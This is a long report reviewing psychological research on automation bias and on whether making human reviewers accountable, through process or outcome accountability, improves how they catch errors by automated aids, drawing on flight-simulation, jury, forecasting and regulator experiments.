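# Does Holding Human Reviewers Accountable Reduce Automation Bias?

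## Automation bias, accountability and how each is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of searching for evidence and weighing it oneself. It matters most for people whose job is to catch the system's mistakes, such as a radiologist reading a scan that software has already marked or a caseworker looking at a risk score. In this report, a reviewer is anyone in such a job who must accept, change or reject the system's output. Reviewers often accept wrong outputs that they had the means to catch. A common proposal for preventing this is to hold them personally accountable for the result, and psychologists have been testing it since the 1990s.

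Much regulation depends on the answer. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation limits fully automated decisions, Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making stresses human discretion, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) cites these as typical of a worldwide pattern found in an earlier analysis of 41 policy documents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls human oversight the safeguard on which every regime relies. EU lawmakers have postponed the AI Act's duties for many high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and for systems under its Annex I to 2 August 2028, according to *AI Omnibus deal*, a critique by the digital-rights network EDRi.

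The evidence that accountability makes reviewers better is more limited than this reliance on them would suggest. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. They write that its size and persistence appear to vary by task, interface and accountability, but cite only a 2017 review, which predates today's chatbots. They list greater accountability for decisions among the possible remedies, but as one that researchers have proposed outside AI.

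### Errors of omission and commission

The usual terms for automation bias errors come from research that the psychologist Linda Skitka ran in the 1990s with Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. A commission error happens when a person follows a wrong automated recommendation, either without checking it or despite evidence against it.

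People who watch a screen for an hour miss things anyway, which could explain omission errors without automation bias. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that tested this. Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes on a desktop computer. Most of their attention went to keeping a symbol for their aircraft on a moving target with a joystick. Meanwhile, they had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and other buttons when gauges went into the red. There were 100 such events.

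Half of the students also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong directive on six others, so its alarms and its directives were each about 94% reliable. The experimenters warned the students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the gauges and the map were always right. The students could therefore check the aid by looking at another quarter of the same screen.

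Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, so ordinary lapses of attention do not explain the misses. The wrong directives caused even more errors. Aided students followed an average of 3.92 of the six, nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none. They followed the aid into error even though they underestimated its reliability, putting it at 81 to 82% on average, well below the true figure. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring did so more often.

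And yet the aid helped. Across all 100 events the aided students made 88.67 correct responses and the unaided students 83.68. The report's figures allow a breakdown of that difference:

| | Aided students | Unaided students |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 88 events where the aid worked | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct on the 12 events where it failed | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| Correct on all 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

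Students with the aid gave about eleven more correct responses than students without it where the aid worked, and about six fewer where it failed. Part of that shortfall is an artefact, since the unaided students never received a wrong directive and so could not follow one. The abstract of the journal article, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), leads with the finding that people without the aid out-performed people with it. That is true only of the events on which the aid failed, and people with the aid did better over the session as a whole.

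The breakdown also suggests how much a remedy could improve scores. The aid handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, and aided students scored almost exactly the same. A student who kept the aid's help on those 88 events and matched the unaided group on the other twelve would have scored about 95. A student who ignored the aid would have scored about 84. A remedy should therefore encourage selective checking, since merely making people use the aid less would do harm in a setting like this one. The setting was simple, however. The participants were students earning course credit, although *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes them as flight crews, and they faced no consequences for missing a gauge.

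Button presses also don't show why a student followed a wrong directive. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, separate two possibilities. In what they call weak automation bias, the person never consults easily available evidence that contradicts the machine. In strong automation bias, the person has seen the evidence and defers to the machine anyway. Accountability might correct the weak form by pressing reviewers to look harder, but it has no obvious effect on a reviewer who has already looked and concluded that the computer must know better.

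Both forms require that the person could have used contrary evidence. A reviewer with no independent source to consult may let just as many errors through, but Jovchevski and colleagues would not call that automation bias. They also exclude operators with unreasonable workloads.

### What accountability means, and what it does not

Accountability is the expectation of having to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can judge it. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter written for the American intelligence agencies, break it down into who must answer to whom, for what, under which ground rules and with what consequences. A loan officer who defends every approval before a committee the next morning and a content moderator whose employer reviews one decision in a thousand are both accountable, but there is little reason to expect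 them to behave alike. A finding about one form of accountability therefore may not apply to another.

Two of these forms, process accountability and outcome accountability, come up often. Under process accountability, a reviewer has to justify how she reached a decision, for example by explaining which records she compared with the machine's output. Under outcome accountability, evaluators judge her only on how the decision turned out.

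Reviewers' formal accountability can also differ from how accountable they feel. Hall, Frink and Buckley (2015), in *An accountability account*, a review of workplace research, concentrate on felt accountability, meaning how answerable a person feels whatever the formal arrangement. In their view, the person must believe that an evaluation might take place, that it could involve giving an explanation to an audience whose opinion counts, and that rewards or sanctions depend on it, but no evaluation ever has to happen. They treat accountability as a state of mind because people act on their own reading of a situation and not on the organisation chart. A job description that makes someone "accountable for all AI-assisted decisions" may thus produce no felt accountability, and a conscientious person may feel plenty of it without such a description.

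Responsibility is the closest of three ideas that are easily confused with accountability, and some researchers use the two words interchangeably. Hall and colleagues report that accountability differs because it adds an external audience. A person can feel responsible for a task without having to answer to anyone else for it.

Legal liability is exposure to damages or penalties after something goes wrong. It may fall on the employer rather than the reviewer, and a reviewer can be liable for years without ever expecting to explain a particular decision.

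Finally, a financial incentive pays people for good results without requiring them to give reasons. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested a performance bonus on 2,784 participants who reviewed AI-suggested readings of carbon dioxide emissions from company reports, and found no consistent effect. This is evidence against bonuses as a remedy, but only weak evidence about accountability, because people can earn a bonus without defending their decisions. Accountability and financial incentives can overlap, since the consequences of an evaluation can include money, but experiments can separate them. *The social context of accountability*, a study of people rating others' job performance, led some raters to expect feedback on their justifications and others to expect a reward.

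### Accepted errors, needless overrides and checks

A reviewer verifies an output by comparing it with independent evidence before accepting it, and overrides an output by deciding against it. Reviewers can err by accepting a bad output or by overriding a good one. Research on automation has long treated these as opposite failures. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces the pair to a 1997 typology that called them misuse and disuse. More recent work calls them over-reliance and under-reliance. Beck and colleagues, whose participants were correcting data, call them undercorrection and overcorrection.

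A remedy should be judged on both failures, accepting wrong outputs and overriding correct ones, although people worry mainly about the first. Suppose, as an invented example, that a system gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right on 90. Because there are only two possible answers, overriding the system always gives the right decision when its output is wrong and the wrong decision when its output is correct. Four reviewers go through the cases.

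| Reviewer | Wrong outputs accepted (of 10) | Correct outputs overridden (of 90) | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything unread | 10 | 0 | 90 |
| Checks now and then | 6 | 2 | 92 |
| Checks now and then, then tosses a coin over each output still standing and overrides half | 3 | 46 | 51 |
| Checks the doubtful cases properly | 3 | 2 | 95 |

The coin-tosser halves the number of accepted errors without looking at any more evidence. In a study that reported only accepted errors, this reviewer would appear to do as well as the one in the last row. A real reviewer who becomes nervous about blame and starts to distrust everything the machine produces would generate much the same data.

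Distrusting the system can be justified when a missed error does far more harm than a needless override. In the example, the coin-tosser catches three more errors than the occasional checker but makes 44 more needless overrides, which is better overall only if a missed error does at least about fifteen times as much harm as a needless override. Making this comparison requires both the rate of missed errors and the rate of needless overrides.

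Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for the two rates. The reviewer who reads nothing still scores 90, and someone who accepted eight wrong outputs and overrode no correct ones would score 92, the same as the occasional checker. Agreement with the machine is a worse measure, because it falls both when people catch errors and when they reject good advice. Both measures are still popular. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions and thirteen reported over-reliance, but only eight reported under-reliance separately.

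Some experiments use two finer measures. The participant answers alone, sees the AI's advice, and then may revise. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a participant who started out wrong switched to correct advice. Relative self-reliance is the share in which a participant who started out right kept their answer despite wrong advice. This method separates people whom the AI misled from people who would have made the same mistake unaided. But many reviewers at work see the AI's answer before forming their own. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis had people answer first, and twenty used novices, so some caution is needed in applying their results to a hospital or a benefits office.

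Experimenters also measure verification behaviour directly, because none of these rates shows whether anyone checked. They record how long participants spend on a case, how often they click through to the underlying data, and which sources they open. In a simulator study, Mosier, Skitka and Heers asked whether airline pilots double-checked the automation against other cues. Such measures can reveal a change in behaviour even when errors are too rare to count, but they are easy to over-interpret. A reviewer may spend the extra time composing a justification, or open a document without reading the line that matters. A reviewer may also read that line and still follow the machine's advice, which is the strong form of automation bias. Verification measures therefore need to be interpreted alongside the two error rates.

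### From the demand to justify to the error found

If accountability is to reduce automation bias, several things have to happen in order:

1. The reviewer expects, before deciding, that someone may ask for a justification, and this expectation changes how the reviewer thinks.
2. The reviewer feels answerable for the decision, including the part of it that came from the machine.
3. The feeling turns into more effort.
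4. The effort goes into comparing the output with independent evidence.
5. The comparison exposes the error, and the reviewer overrides the output.

The sequence can fail at any step. At the fourth, the reviewer may also respond defensively, choosing what is easiest to justify or least likely to attract blame instead of what seems most accurate. One reviewer may follow the machine every time because nobody gets into trouble for doing so, while another may override whatever looks risky.

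The last step depends least on the reviewer's state of mind. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person overseeing an AI system needs four things to be effective: the power to change what happens, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. Requiring reviewers to justify their decisions mainly affects their intentions. It may also make them more attentive, but it cannot give them a second source of evidence, the expertise to interpret it, or the time to consult it.

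## How expecting to justify a judgement changes the way people think

Of the five steps between demanding a justification and finding an error, psychologists have studied the first one longest, mostly without involving machines. People do think differently when they expect to explain themselves to someone, but in several ways, not all of which improve their judgements.

### Why an unknown audience makes people think harder

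The most influential theory comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who developed it in the 1980s. It assumes that people want the approval of whoever will question them and want to do as little mental work as they can. Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, argue that people who know what their audience thinks can achieve both by agreeing with it, while people who have already committed themselves mostly think up reasons why they were right. People who have no position yet and don't know what the audience wants to hear can't use either shortcut, so their best preparation is to imagine the objections a critic might raise and look for weaknesses in their own reasoning. Tetlock calls this preemptive self-criticism.

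The three psychologists tested the theory on 325 people, who gave their views on affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some participants believed that their answers were anonymous. The others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a taped conversation. The experimenters told some of this second group that the other person was liberal, told some that the person was conservative, and told the rest nothing about the person's views. Participants also wrote down their private thoughts on each issue, either before or after they stated a position.

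Coders scored these thoughts from 1 to 7 for integrative complexity, which measures how many sides of an issue a person recognises and whether the person connects them. Someone who only calls the death penalty barbaric scores 1. Someone who feels torn between disgust at certain crimes and fear of executing an innocent person scores 3. Someone who connects these considerations, for instance by supporting the penalty only where guilt is beyond doubt, scores 5. The results supported the theory's prediction that thinking would be most complex among people who did not know their listener's views and who wrote down their thoughts before taking a position.

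However, complex thinking can still be mistaken, and experimenters cannot score an opinion on the death penalty as right or wrong. To test whether accountability improves judgement, they need a task that has a true answer or one in which people make a known mistake.

### Being told before or after seeing the evidence

Tetlock's *Accountability and the Perseverance of First Impressions* (1983) had already tested whether accountability reduces the primacy effect, the tendency for early facts in a series to influence people too much. According to *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* (Schillemans, 2022), 72 students acted as jurors in a murder case and had two minutes to think about the evidence before they had to recall it. *Accountability* (Tetlock and Boettger, 1989) reports that those who expected to justify their verdict remembered more of the evidence and no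 longer showed the primacy effect. However, *Hour of Judgment*, Sluga's doctoral thesis on accountability experiments, notes that the effect shrank only when participants knew, before they began evaluating the evidence, that they would have to justify their verdict.

Tetlock and Kim (1987), in *Accountability and Judgment Processes in a Personality Prediction Task*, used a task with correct answers. Participants saw how real people had answered 16 items of a personality test and had to predict their answers to another 16. One group expected to remain anonymous. A second was told before seeing the first 16 answers that they would have to justify their predictions, and a third was told only afterward. The group told in advance predicted more accurately than the other two. They also formed more complex impressions of the test-takers, and their confidence matched their accuracy better. Tetlock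 and Boettger add that the increase in complexity statistically accounted for the gains in accuracy and in confidence, which is some evidence that preemptive self-criticism is the mechanism.

Accountability seems to change how people take in evidence, rather than just making them more careful about their final answer. If it only made them more careful, the late warning should have worked as well as the early one, because the third group still had time to reconsider before answering. Someone who has formed an impression after three facts tends to interpret the fourth in light of that impression, and a later request for reasons does not undo that interpretation.

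### When extra effort helps

Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this literature in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). They concluded that accountability is most likely to produce effortful, self-critical thinking under these conditions:

1. People learn that they are accountable before they form an opinion.
2. They do not know the audience's views.
3. The audience wants an accurate judgement.
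4. It cares about how they reached the judgement more than about a particular outcome.
5. It is reasonably well informed.
6. It has a legitimate reason to ask.

Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement, and that the ones that do are specialised and take patience to set up. For accountability to help, he added, people must respect the audience and must not feel pressure to justify what they have already said or done.

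The evidence for the six conditions is uneven. Experiments have varied the first two directly, with fairly clear results, but the fourth has become harder to defend since 1999. Even if an employer met all six, the immediate result would only be more effort. Whether that effort improves the judgement depends on where the error comes from. *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making* (Lerner and Tetlock, 2003) therefore distinguishes cases in which accountability reduces a bias, has no effect on it or makes it worse.

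Accountability reduces biases that arise when people stop thinking too early, including the primacy effect, overconfidence and overattribution. Overattribution means explaining someone's behaviour by their character and overlooking the pressures on them. For example, readers may take an essay to express its writer's real opinion even when the writer had little choice about which side to argue. In all three cases, people already have the information they need to correct the mistake and only have to give it more thought.

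Expecting to justify a judgement does little to reduce biases that come from not knowing a rule. Suppose one machine part in 100 is faulty, and a test flags 90% of faulty parts and 9% of sound ones. Among 10,000 parts, it will flag 90 faulty parts and 891 sound ones, so a flagged part has only about a 9% chance of being faulty. Many people would put the chance near 90%. Someone who has never learned how to combine these rates will not work out Bayes' theorem merely because a supervisor will ask about the answer. Lerner and Tetlock argued in their 1999 review that accountability sometimes has no effect because extra effort cannot make up for missing training.

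Some biases get worse because people are trying harder. Tetlock and Boettger asked 160 undergraduates to predict, among other things, the grades of a student called Robert. Some learned only how many hours a week he studied, either 3 or 31. Others also learned that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, or that his longest relationship had lasted two months. Raters in a pretest had judged these extra facts useless for predicting grades, and participants were told they did not have to use the information. Useless facts tend to pull predictions towards the average, which is called the dilution effect. This effect was stronger among participants who expected to justify their predictions.

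Caution alone does not explain why accountable people made moderate predictions, even though such predictions are easier to defend. Accountable people also responded more strongly than other participants to additional relevant facts, such as whether Robert found his courses boring, which general caution would not produce. They were using more of all the information they were given but were no better at telling which of it mattered.

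Having to give a reason can also distort a choice between options. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014), a review of experiments, reports that people who had to justify their procedure showed the decoy effect, in which adding a third, clearly inferior option makes the one that beats it more attractive. This is probably because the comparison with the decoy gives them an easy justification.

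### Judging how people decide or how the decision turns out

Lerner and Tetlock's fourth condition is process accountability rather than outcome accountability. Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates made an early comparison of the two in 1996, when they had participants estimate probabilities in a task about other people's attitudes. Participants who had to justify their process gave better-calibrated estimates than those judged on results. Estimates are well calibrated when, for example, about 70% of the things a person calls 70% likely turn out to be true.

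Siegel-Jacobs and Yates suggested two reasons why holding people accountable for results might work less well than holding them accountable for their process. People judged on results may become too anxious to think well, and they get no guidance. Neither reason has much support. Sluga found only one study of this kind that measured stress, and stress was about equal under the two forms of accountability. Experimenters also rarely tell process-accountable participants what a good process would be, so these participants get little guidance either. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates also found no difference between the groups in how much information people looked up. This matters because a reviewer who thinks more carefully about what is already on the screen but opens no other documents has not verified anything.

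Most later laboratory comparisons have also favoured process accountability, though the advantage may be smaller than it first seemed. Sluga repeated a 2011 experiment by de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga in which people learn to predict a value from several cues. Process accountability again gave better results, but the advantage was about half as large as in the original and the statistical support was much weaker. De Langhe and colleagues had also found that outcome accountability gave better results in tasks where people must take in a pattern as a whole. Other researchers failed to replicate another well-known result, that process accountability makes people less likely to keep putting money into a failing project.

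Patil and colleagues object, more basically, that the laboratory comparisons do not isolate the difference between process and outcome accountability. Participants under process accountability usually expected an interview and did not know which procedures the interviewer would approve of. Participants under outcome accountability often knew the standard they had to meet, and some never spoke to anyone and only received a bonus for good results. So the advantage of process accountability could come from uncertainty about the audience, which Tetlock's theory predicts, or from being treated as someone whose views are worth hearing. Employees in a workplace with a manual face less of this uncertainty, because they know the approved procedure and can satisfy an evaluator by following it, even when it is a bad one.

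In *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (2017), Patil, Tetlock and Barbara Mellers found that process accountability promotes excessive conformity to standard practice, while outcome accountability promotes excessive deviation from it. Which of these does more harm must depend on how good the standard practice is, and on whether people who depart from it can find out if they were right.

Forecasters can eventually find out whether their judgements were right. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, ran a ten-month experiment in a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. They trained 1,850 people in good forecasting practice and randomly assigned them to process accountability, outcome accountability or an equal mixture of the two. Participants could forecast up to 137 events, such as whether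 North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date. Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst score. A forecaster who gives 75% to an event that then occurs scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125.

The averaged forecasts of the outcome group scored 0.277, those of the mixed group 0.297 and those of the process group 0.330. Individual forecasters in the process and outcome groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but those in the outcome group were more accurate on later ones, which suggests that they were learning. Outcome-accountable forecasters received an accuracy score whenever a question closed, about three times a month, whereas process-accountable forecasters learned what had happened but did not see their accuracy scores until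 the season ended. They instead received a monthly process score, based half on counts of behaviour, such as the number of links in their written justifications, and half on other forecasters' ratings of their reasoning.

The process group wrote more convincing justifications. Readers changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time after seeing one, compared with 8.2% for the outcome group's justifications. But when readers changed a forecast, their accuracy improved by about the same amount whichever group had written the justification. Pressure to explain themselves well seems to have made people more persuasive without making their reasons more informative.

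Chang and colleagues also compared outcome accountability with no accountability and found a larger difference (0.28 against 0.41). This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the unaccountable group was not randomly assigned and received neither training nor feedback. The lack of training probably mattered little, since untrained forecasters under outcome accountability did as well as trained ones, but the lack of feedback could explain much of the gap.

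### What happens to decision time, recall and accuracy

In the broadest overview, *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen (2019) reviewed 266 experiments from 211 articles published between 1970 and 2016. They found that accountability had many desirable effects on individual decisions and behaviour, but warn that not all of them carry over to public administration. The most common effect was a longer decision time. About 83% of the research took place in laboratories and 73% used students, who showed consistently larger effects than professionals.

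An employer should therefore expect a smaller effect from accountability than the typical experiment found. Published studies may also overstate the effect, because Aleksovska's (2019) search log for the review covers journal articles, books and conference papers, and experiments that found no effect are less likely to appear in any of these.

Longer decision times fit the theory but do not show that people thought better. To investigate further, Schillemans gave professionals a version of Tetlock's murder trial, adapted into a case that a regulator might handle: a semi-public organisation has gone bankrupt, and its chief executive may have mismanaged it. Participants read 18 pieces of information, nine pointing towards mismanagement and nine away from it. They could not take notes or go back. They then rated the likelihood of mismanagement from 0 to 100 and justified their rating from memory.

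In Schillemans's first two samples, 86 students and 77 professional regulators, the written instructions for some participants said that someone would assess their judgement. This notice made no difference to anything he measured, and he learned in discussions afterwards that people had sometimes missed or disregarded it. For the third sample, 85 judges and other legal professionals, he replaced the notice with the prospect of explaining themselves face to face to the peers and professors in the room.

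This time, accountable participants recalled more of the arguments correctly and made fewer mistakes about the case. Schillemans also reports that they took longer and did not give undue weight to the evidence they had read last, but his main text gives test statistics only for recall and mistakes. Accountable participants were no more likely than the others to weigh the arguments against each other instead of listing them.

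The experiment measured accuracy narrowly, by counting the errors in a participant's account of the file, including arguments that were never in it. Accountable judges knew the file better, but the case had no correct verdict, so the experiment could not show whether they also decided better. Knowing the file better is still useful to an employer, since a person who misremembers a file is unlikely to notice that a recommendation contradicts it. But catching a machine's error usually requires looking things up and resisting a recommendation, and the participants had no opportunity to do either.

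### How a typical AI review post compares

In one common arrangement for reviewing AI output, a caseworker reads a claimant's file alongside a system's recommendation, accepts or rejects it, and hears about the case again only if the claimant complains.

In one sense she meets the condition about timing, because she has known since her first day that she is answerable for her decisions. But she is not asked to explain this one until the complaint arrives months later, and by then she has a decision to defend. The system's recommendation is also a problem. Participants in the successful experiments knew they were accountable before they had any view of the case, whereas she may read the system's conclusion before the file, and it can then act as her first impression.

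The caseworker also knows something about her audience. Her employer bought the system, presumably expects staff to agree with it most of the time, and may count how many cases she closes in a day. Experienced professionals do respond to such knowledge. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) found that accountable advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting tended to stress information that their own constituencies would find acceptable. Even if a supervisor never expresses an opinion, the recommendation on the caseworker's screen is a strong hint about which answer the organisation would accept.

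A reviewer may also answer to several people at once, such as a manager who wants speed and an auditor who wants care. Accountable Governance's *Behavioral studies of public sector accountability* summarises an experiment with 270 Dutch regulators, in which conflicting demands had more influence on whether people sought help or procrastinated than the number of bodies they answered to.

Complaints also subject the caseworker to outcome accountability, since an investigation starts from a decision that went wrong. The favourable results from the forecasting tournament may not apply to her, because those forecasters saw a score for every question they had answered, soon after it closed. She gets no feedback about people she wrongly refused who never appealed, or about wrong payments that nobody noticed, so she can't learn from those mistakes.

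The remaining conditions are easier to meet. An employer has a legitimate reason to ask about her decisions, and a supervisor who used to handle the same cases is well informed about the file, though perhaps not about how the system works. Whether that supervisor mainly wants accuracy depends on the office.

If the post did meet every condition, the caseworker would probably give more thought to everything in front of her, including the page of explanation if the system adds one to each recommendation. The students who expected to justify themselves gave more weight to Robert's tennis games, even though the games had no bearing on his grades.

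## The flight-simulation experiments of 1996 to 2000

Participants in Tetlock's experiments judged trials, essays and strangers' personalities without advice from a machine. The claim that accountability also reduces automation bias rests mostly on a few flight-simulation experiments by Skitka, Mosier and their colleagues. Students made fewer errors when they were held accountable for certain aspects of their performance. Professional pilots did not improve significantly when experimenters made them accountable, although the pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors.

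### The first reports

The group combined the two subjects in a one-page conference paper, *Automation and Accountability in a Low Fidelity Flight Task* (Heers, Marchioro and colleagues, 1994). A low-fidelity task is a simplified simulation of flying, much less realistic than a replica cockpit.

Two years later, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) reported fuller results in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, which covered studies of two groups of people in a simulated cockpit. Those who felt accountable for their accuracy or performance were significantly less likely to show automation bias. In a companion paper, *Automation Bias, Accountability, and Verification Behaviors* (1996), the same four researchers identified the groups as students and airline pilots. They also reported that people who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely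 to verify it.

Both papers present accountability as a remedy, but these results compare people who felt accountable with people who did not, rather than groups that the experimenters had assigned to be accountable or not. Random assignment makes groups alike on average, so a later difference between them can be attributed to the accountability instruction. People who feel accountable without being assigned to a group may also differ from the rest in many other ways.

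The group later published separate articles about pilots (1998) and students (2000). The 1996 papers probably describe at least some of the same experiments, so counting each publication as a separate confirmation would overstate the amount of evidence.

### Students who had to answer for their accuracy

The strongest evidence that accountability reduces automation bias comes from *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000). The researchers gave students the kind of desktop flight task they had previously used to compare people with and without an automated aid, but this time varied how accountable the students were.

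Skitka, Mosier and Burdick studied what they call social accountability. They describe it as "pressure to attend to more information" and to combine that information in more complicated ways, in a passage quoted by Wilkins (2019) in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, a master's thesis on people working with automation. This definition is awkward because it includes the effect the experiment was supposed to look for. A student who expects an interview and pays no more attention than before is still accountable in the ordinary sense, and in the sense this report uses. The definition doesn't affect the results as long as the experimenters compared students by the instructions they received, but it makes it easy to forget that the extra attention is a finding and could have failed to appear.

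Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. According to Wilkins, the experiment reduced both omission and commission errors.

The fall in omission errors is better evidence of real monitoring than the fall in commission errors. A student who distrusts the aid can avoid commission errors by ignoring all its directives, but omission errors involve events for which the aid gives no directive, so the student has to watch the gauges and the map unprompted to catch them. Even so, the fall in omission errors isn't perfect evidence. In the group's experiment on aided and unaided students, Skitka counted any response to an unannounced event as noticing it, even if the student pressed the wrong button, so a jumpy student could have avoided some omission errors by pressing more often.

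The abstract lists only two demands that reduced errors: answering for overall performance and answering for accuracy. Both cover the events on which the aid fails. An employer might ask about other parts of the task, but there is reason to expect those demands to work less well. A student who had to answer only for tracking the target would have good reason to keep looking at it and leave the gauges to the aid. Having to answer for speed would be worse still. A gauge stayed in the red for ten seconds before resetting, which left time to check it before acting on a directive, but a student who had to explain slow responses would do better to press the button as soon as the aid issued the directive.

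Many jobs have the same problem. A claims handler whose manager asks every week how many cases were closed is accountable, and may feel it strongly, but the easiest way to satisfy that manager is to accept the system's recommendations faster.

The demand did not have to be very specific, however. Holding students accountable for their overall performance also helped, although this did not explicitly require them to check the aid. A demand for accuracy was enough, even though accuracy is a standard for results and most laboratory comparisons favour process accountability. It may have been enough because the group's usual instructions told students that the gauges and the map were always right, so a student who wanted to be accurate knew exactly where to look. A caseworker who is told to be accurate may not know which of her documents would expose a mistake by the system.

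### Why students missed events and followed wrong directives

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick concluded that the two kinds of error have different causes. Students made omission errors through lapses of vigilance, relying on the aid to watch for events and missing those it did not report. They made commission errors partly because they did not take other information into account and partly because they believed the aid's judgement was better than their own.

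In her report to NASA, Skitka had tried to find out whether people follow wrong directives because they overlook the contrary evidence or because they discount it. She used imaginary cases in which nobody could overlook it. Seventy students pictured themselves as airline pilots who hear a bang and smell smoke. The computer reports a fire in engine 1 and recommends shutting it down. The gauges show that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of this case, which differed in the stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges, and in the distance to the nearest airport. Following the computer scored +1 and following the gauges scored −1, so a general preference for the computer would have made the average positive.

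The average was 0.01. When one source was more reliable, the great majority of students followed it, whether it was the computer or the gauges. Distance from the airport made no significant difference.

People who follow a wrong directive may simply prefer acting to doing nothing, rather than be deferring to a machine. In the flight tasks, the aid usually told students to act, while the gauges implied that no action was needed. Skitka therefore gave 69 other students a case about an overheating car. For half of them, the computer recommended stopping and the gauges showed no problem. For the other half, it was the reverse. The average was −0.01, which again showed no overall preference for the computer.

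These results suggest that people follow wrong directives mainly because they never look at the contrary evidence. If so, accountability would be more likely to help, because it is better suited to making people look than to changing what they believe. But the students in the imaginary cases were told each source's reliability as a percentage, which reviewers almost never are. Someone who has just read "computer 50%, gauges 80%" is unlikely to rely on a vague belief that computers know best. The averages also concealed differences between students. In the aircraft case, many leaned consistently towards the computer and many others towards the gauges.

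Among 39 students with the aid in the earlier flight experiment, those who thought that it helped them respond more accurately made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.59). Students who believe this have little reason to check the aid, so the belief may lead to errors before they see any evidence that contradicts the aid.

Skitka also asked the same students to estimate how often the aid failed. Their estimates correlated negatively with their errors, so students who expected more failures made fewer errors, as one would expect if trust discourages checking. Skitka reports the reverse, that students who considered the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, but this looks like a slip.

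### Professional pilots

The group's best-known test of professionals was less encouraging, because the experimenters varied the pilots' accountability and found no significant effect on performance. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues described the test in *Automation Bias* (1998). The pilots flew "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer displays replace most of the traditional dials, and their simulated flights included automation failures that could lead to both omission and commission errors.

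One of the failures was a false warning of an engine fire, which no other cockpit instrument supported. Every pilot shut down the engine, which was working.

Mosier and colleagues then compared the pilots by how accountable they reported feeling. Those who felt accountable for their performance and for how they interacted with the automation were more likely to double-check it against other cues, and they made fewer errors. The false engine-fire alarm cannot have contributed to that difference in errors, because all the pilots responded to it in the same way. The result is therefore not evidence that feeling accountable protects a pilot against a false alarm as dramatic as this one.

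Pilots also tended to remember seeing evidence of a fire that had never been on their displays, which the researchers named phantom memory. This is a problem for any remedy that depends on asking people to explain themselves. A pilot who says the other instruments confirmed the fire may be sincere, and could convince a supervisor who had no recordings. Explanations help a supervisor detect whether someone checked only if the supervisor can compare them with a record of what was on the screen.

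### What else could link feeling accountable with checking

The result about felt accountability is a correlation. The researchers found it by regrouping pilots according to their answers to a question, after the planned comparison of randomly assigned groups had produced nothing significant. Because the new groups were not randomly assigned, other differences between the pilots could explain the result.

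The pilots' behavior could have shaped how accountable they said they felt, which is the reverse of the effect that interests employers. A pilot who has just spent a flight checking the automation may conclude that she must have felt answerable for it. One who knows that he missed something may prefer to think that catching it was the system's job. People also misremembered what their instruments had shown during the session, so their memories of their own attitudes were probably not completely reliable either.

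Something else about the pilots could also have produced both the feeling and the checking. Some might have had more experience with a particular system, or worked for an airline that trains its crews to cross-check and to see cross-checking as their responsibility. Some may just be more careful people. The students in Skitka's aircraft case also completed personality questionnaires, which provide a little evidence on this last possibility. Conscientiousness was not significantly related to preferring the computer over the gauges. Closed-mindedness was, but only weakly (a correlation of 0.26), and it was the only significant result among many traits, so it could easily be due to chance. However, the aircraft case did not require anyone to look for evidence, which is where a careful person would be expected to stand out.

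The students in the earlier flight experiment showed a pattern like the pilots', even though they had all received the same instructions and nobody had made some of them more accountable than others. Those who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66).

The result may also be due to chance. After a planned test fails, researchers can make many other comparisons in their data, and the more they make, the more likely one is to look significant by accident. The similar results in the 1996 papers would make chance a less likely explanation if they came from different pilots, but they probably did not.

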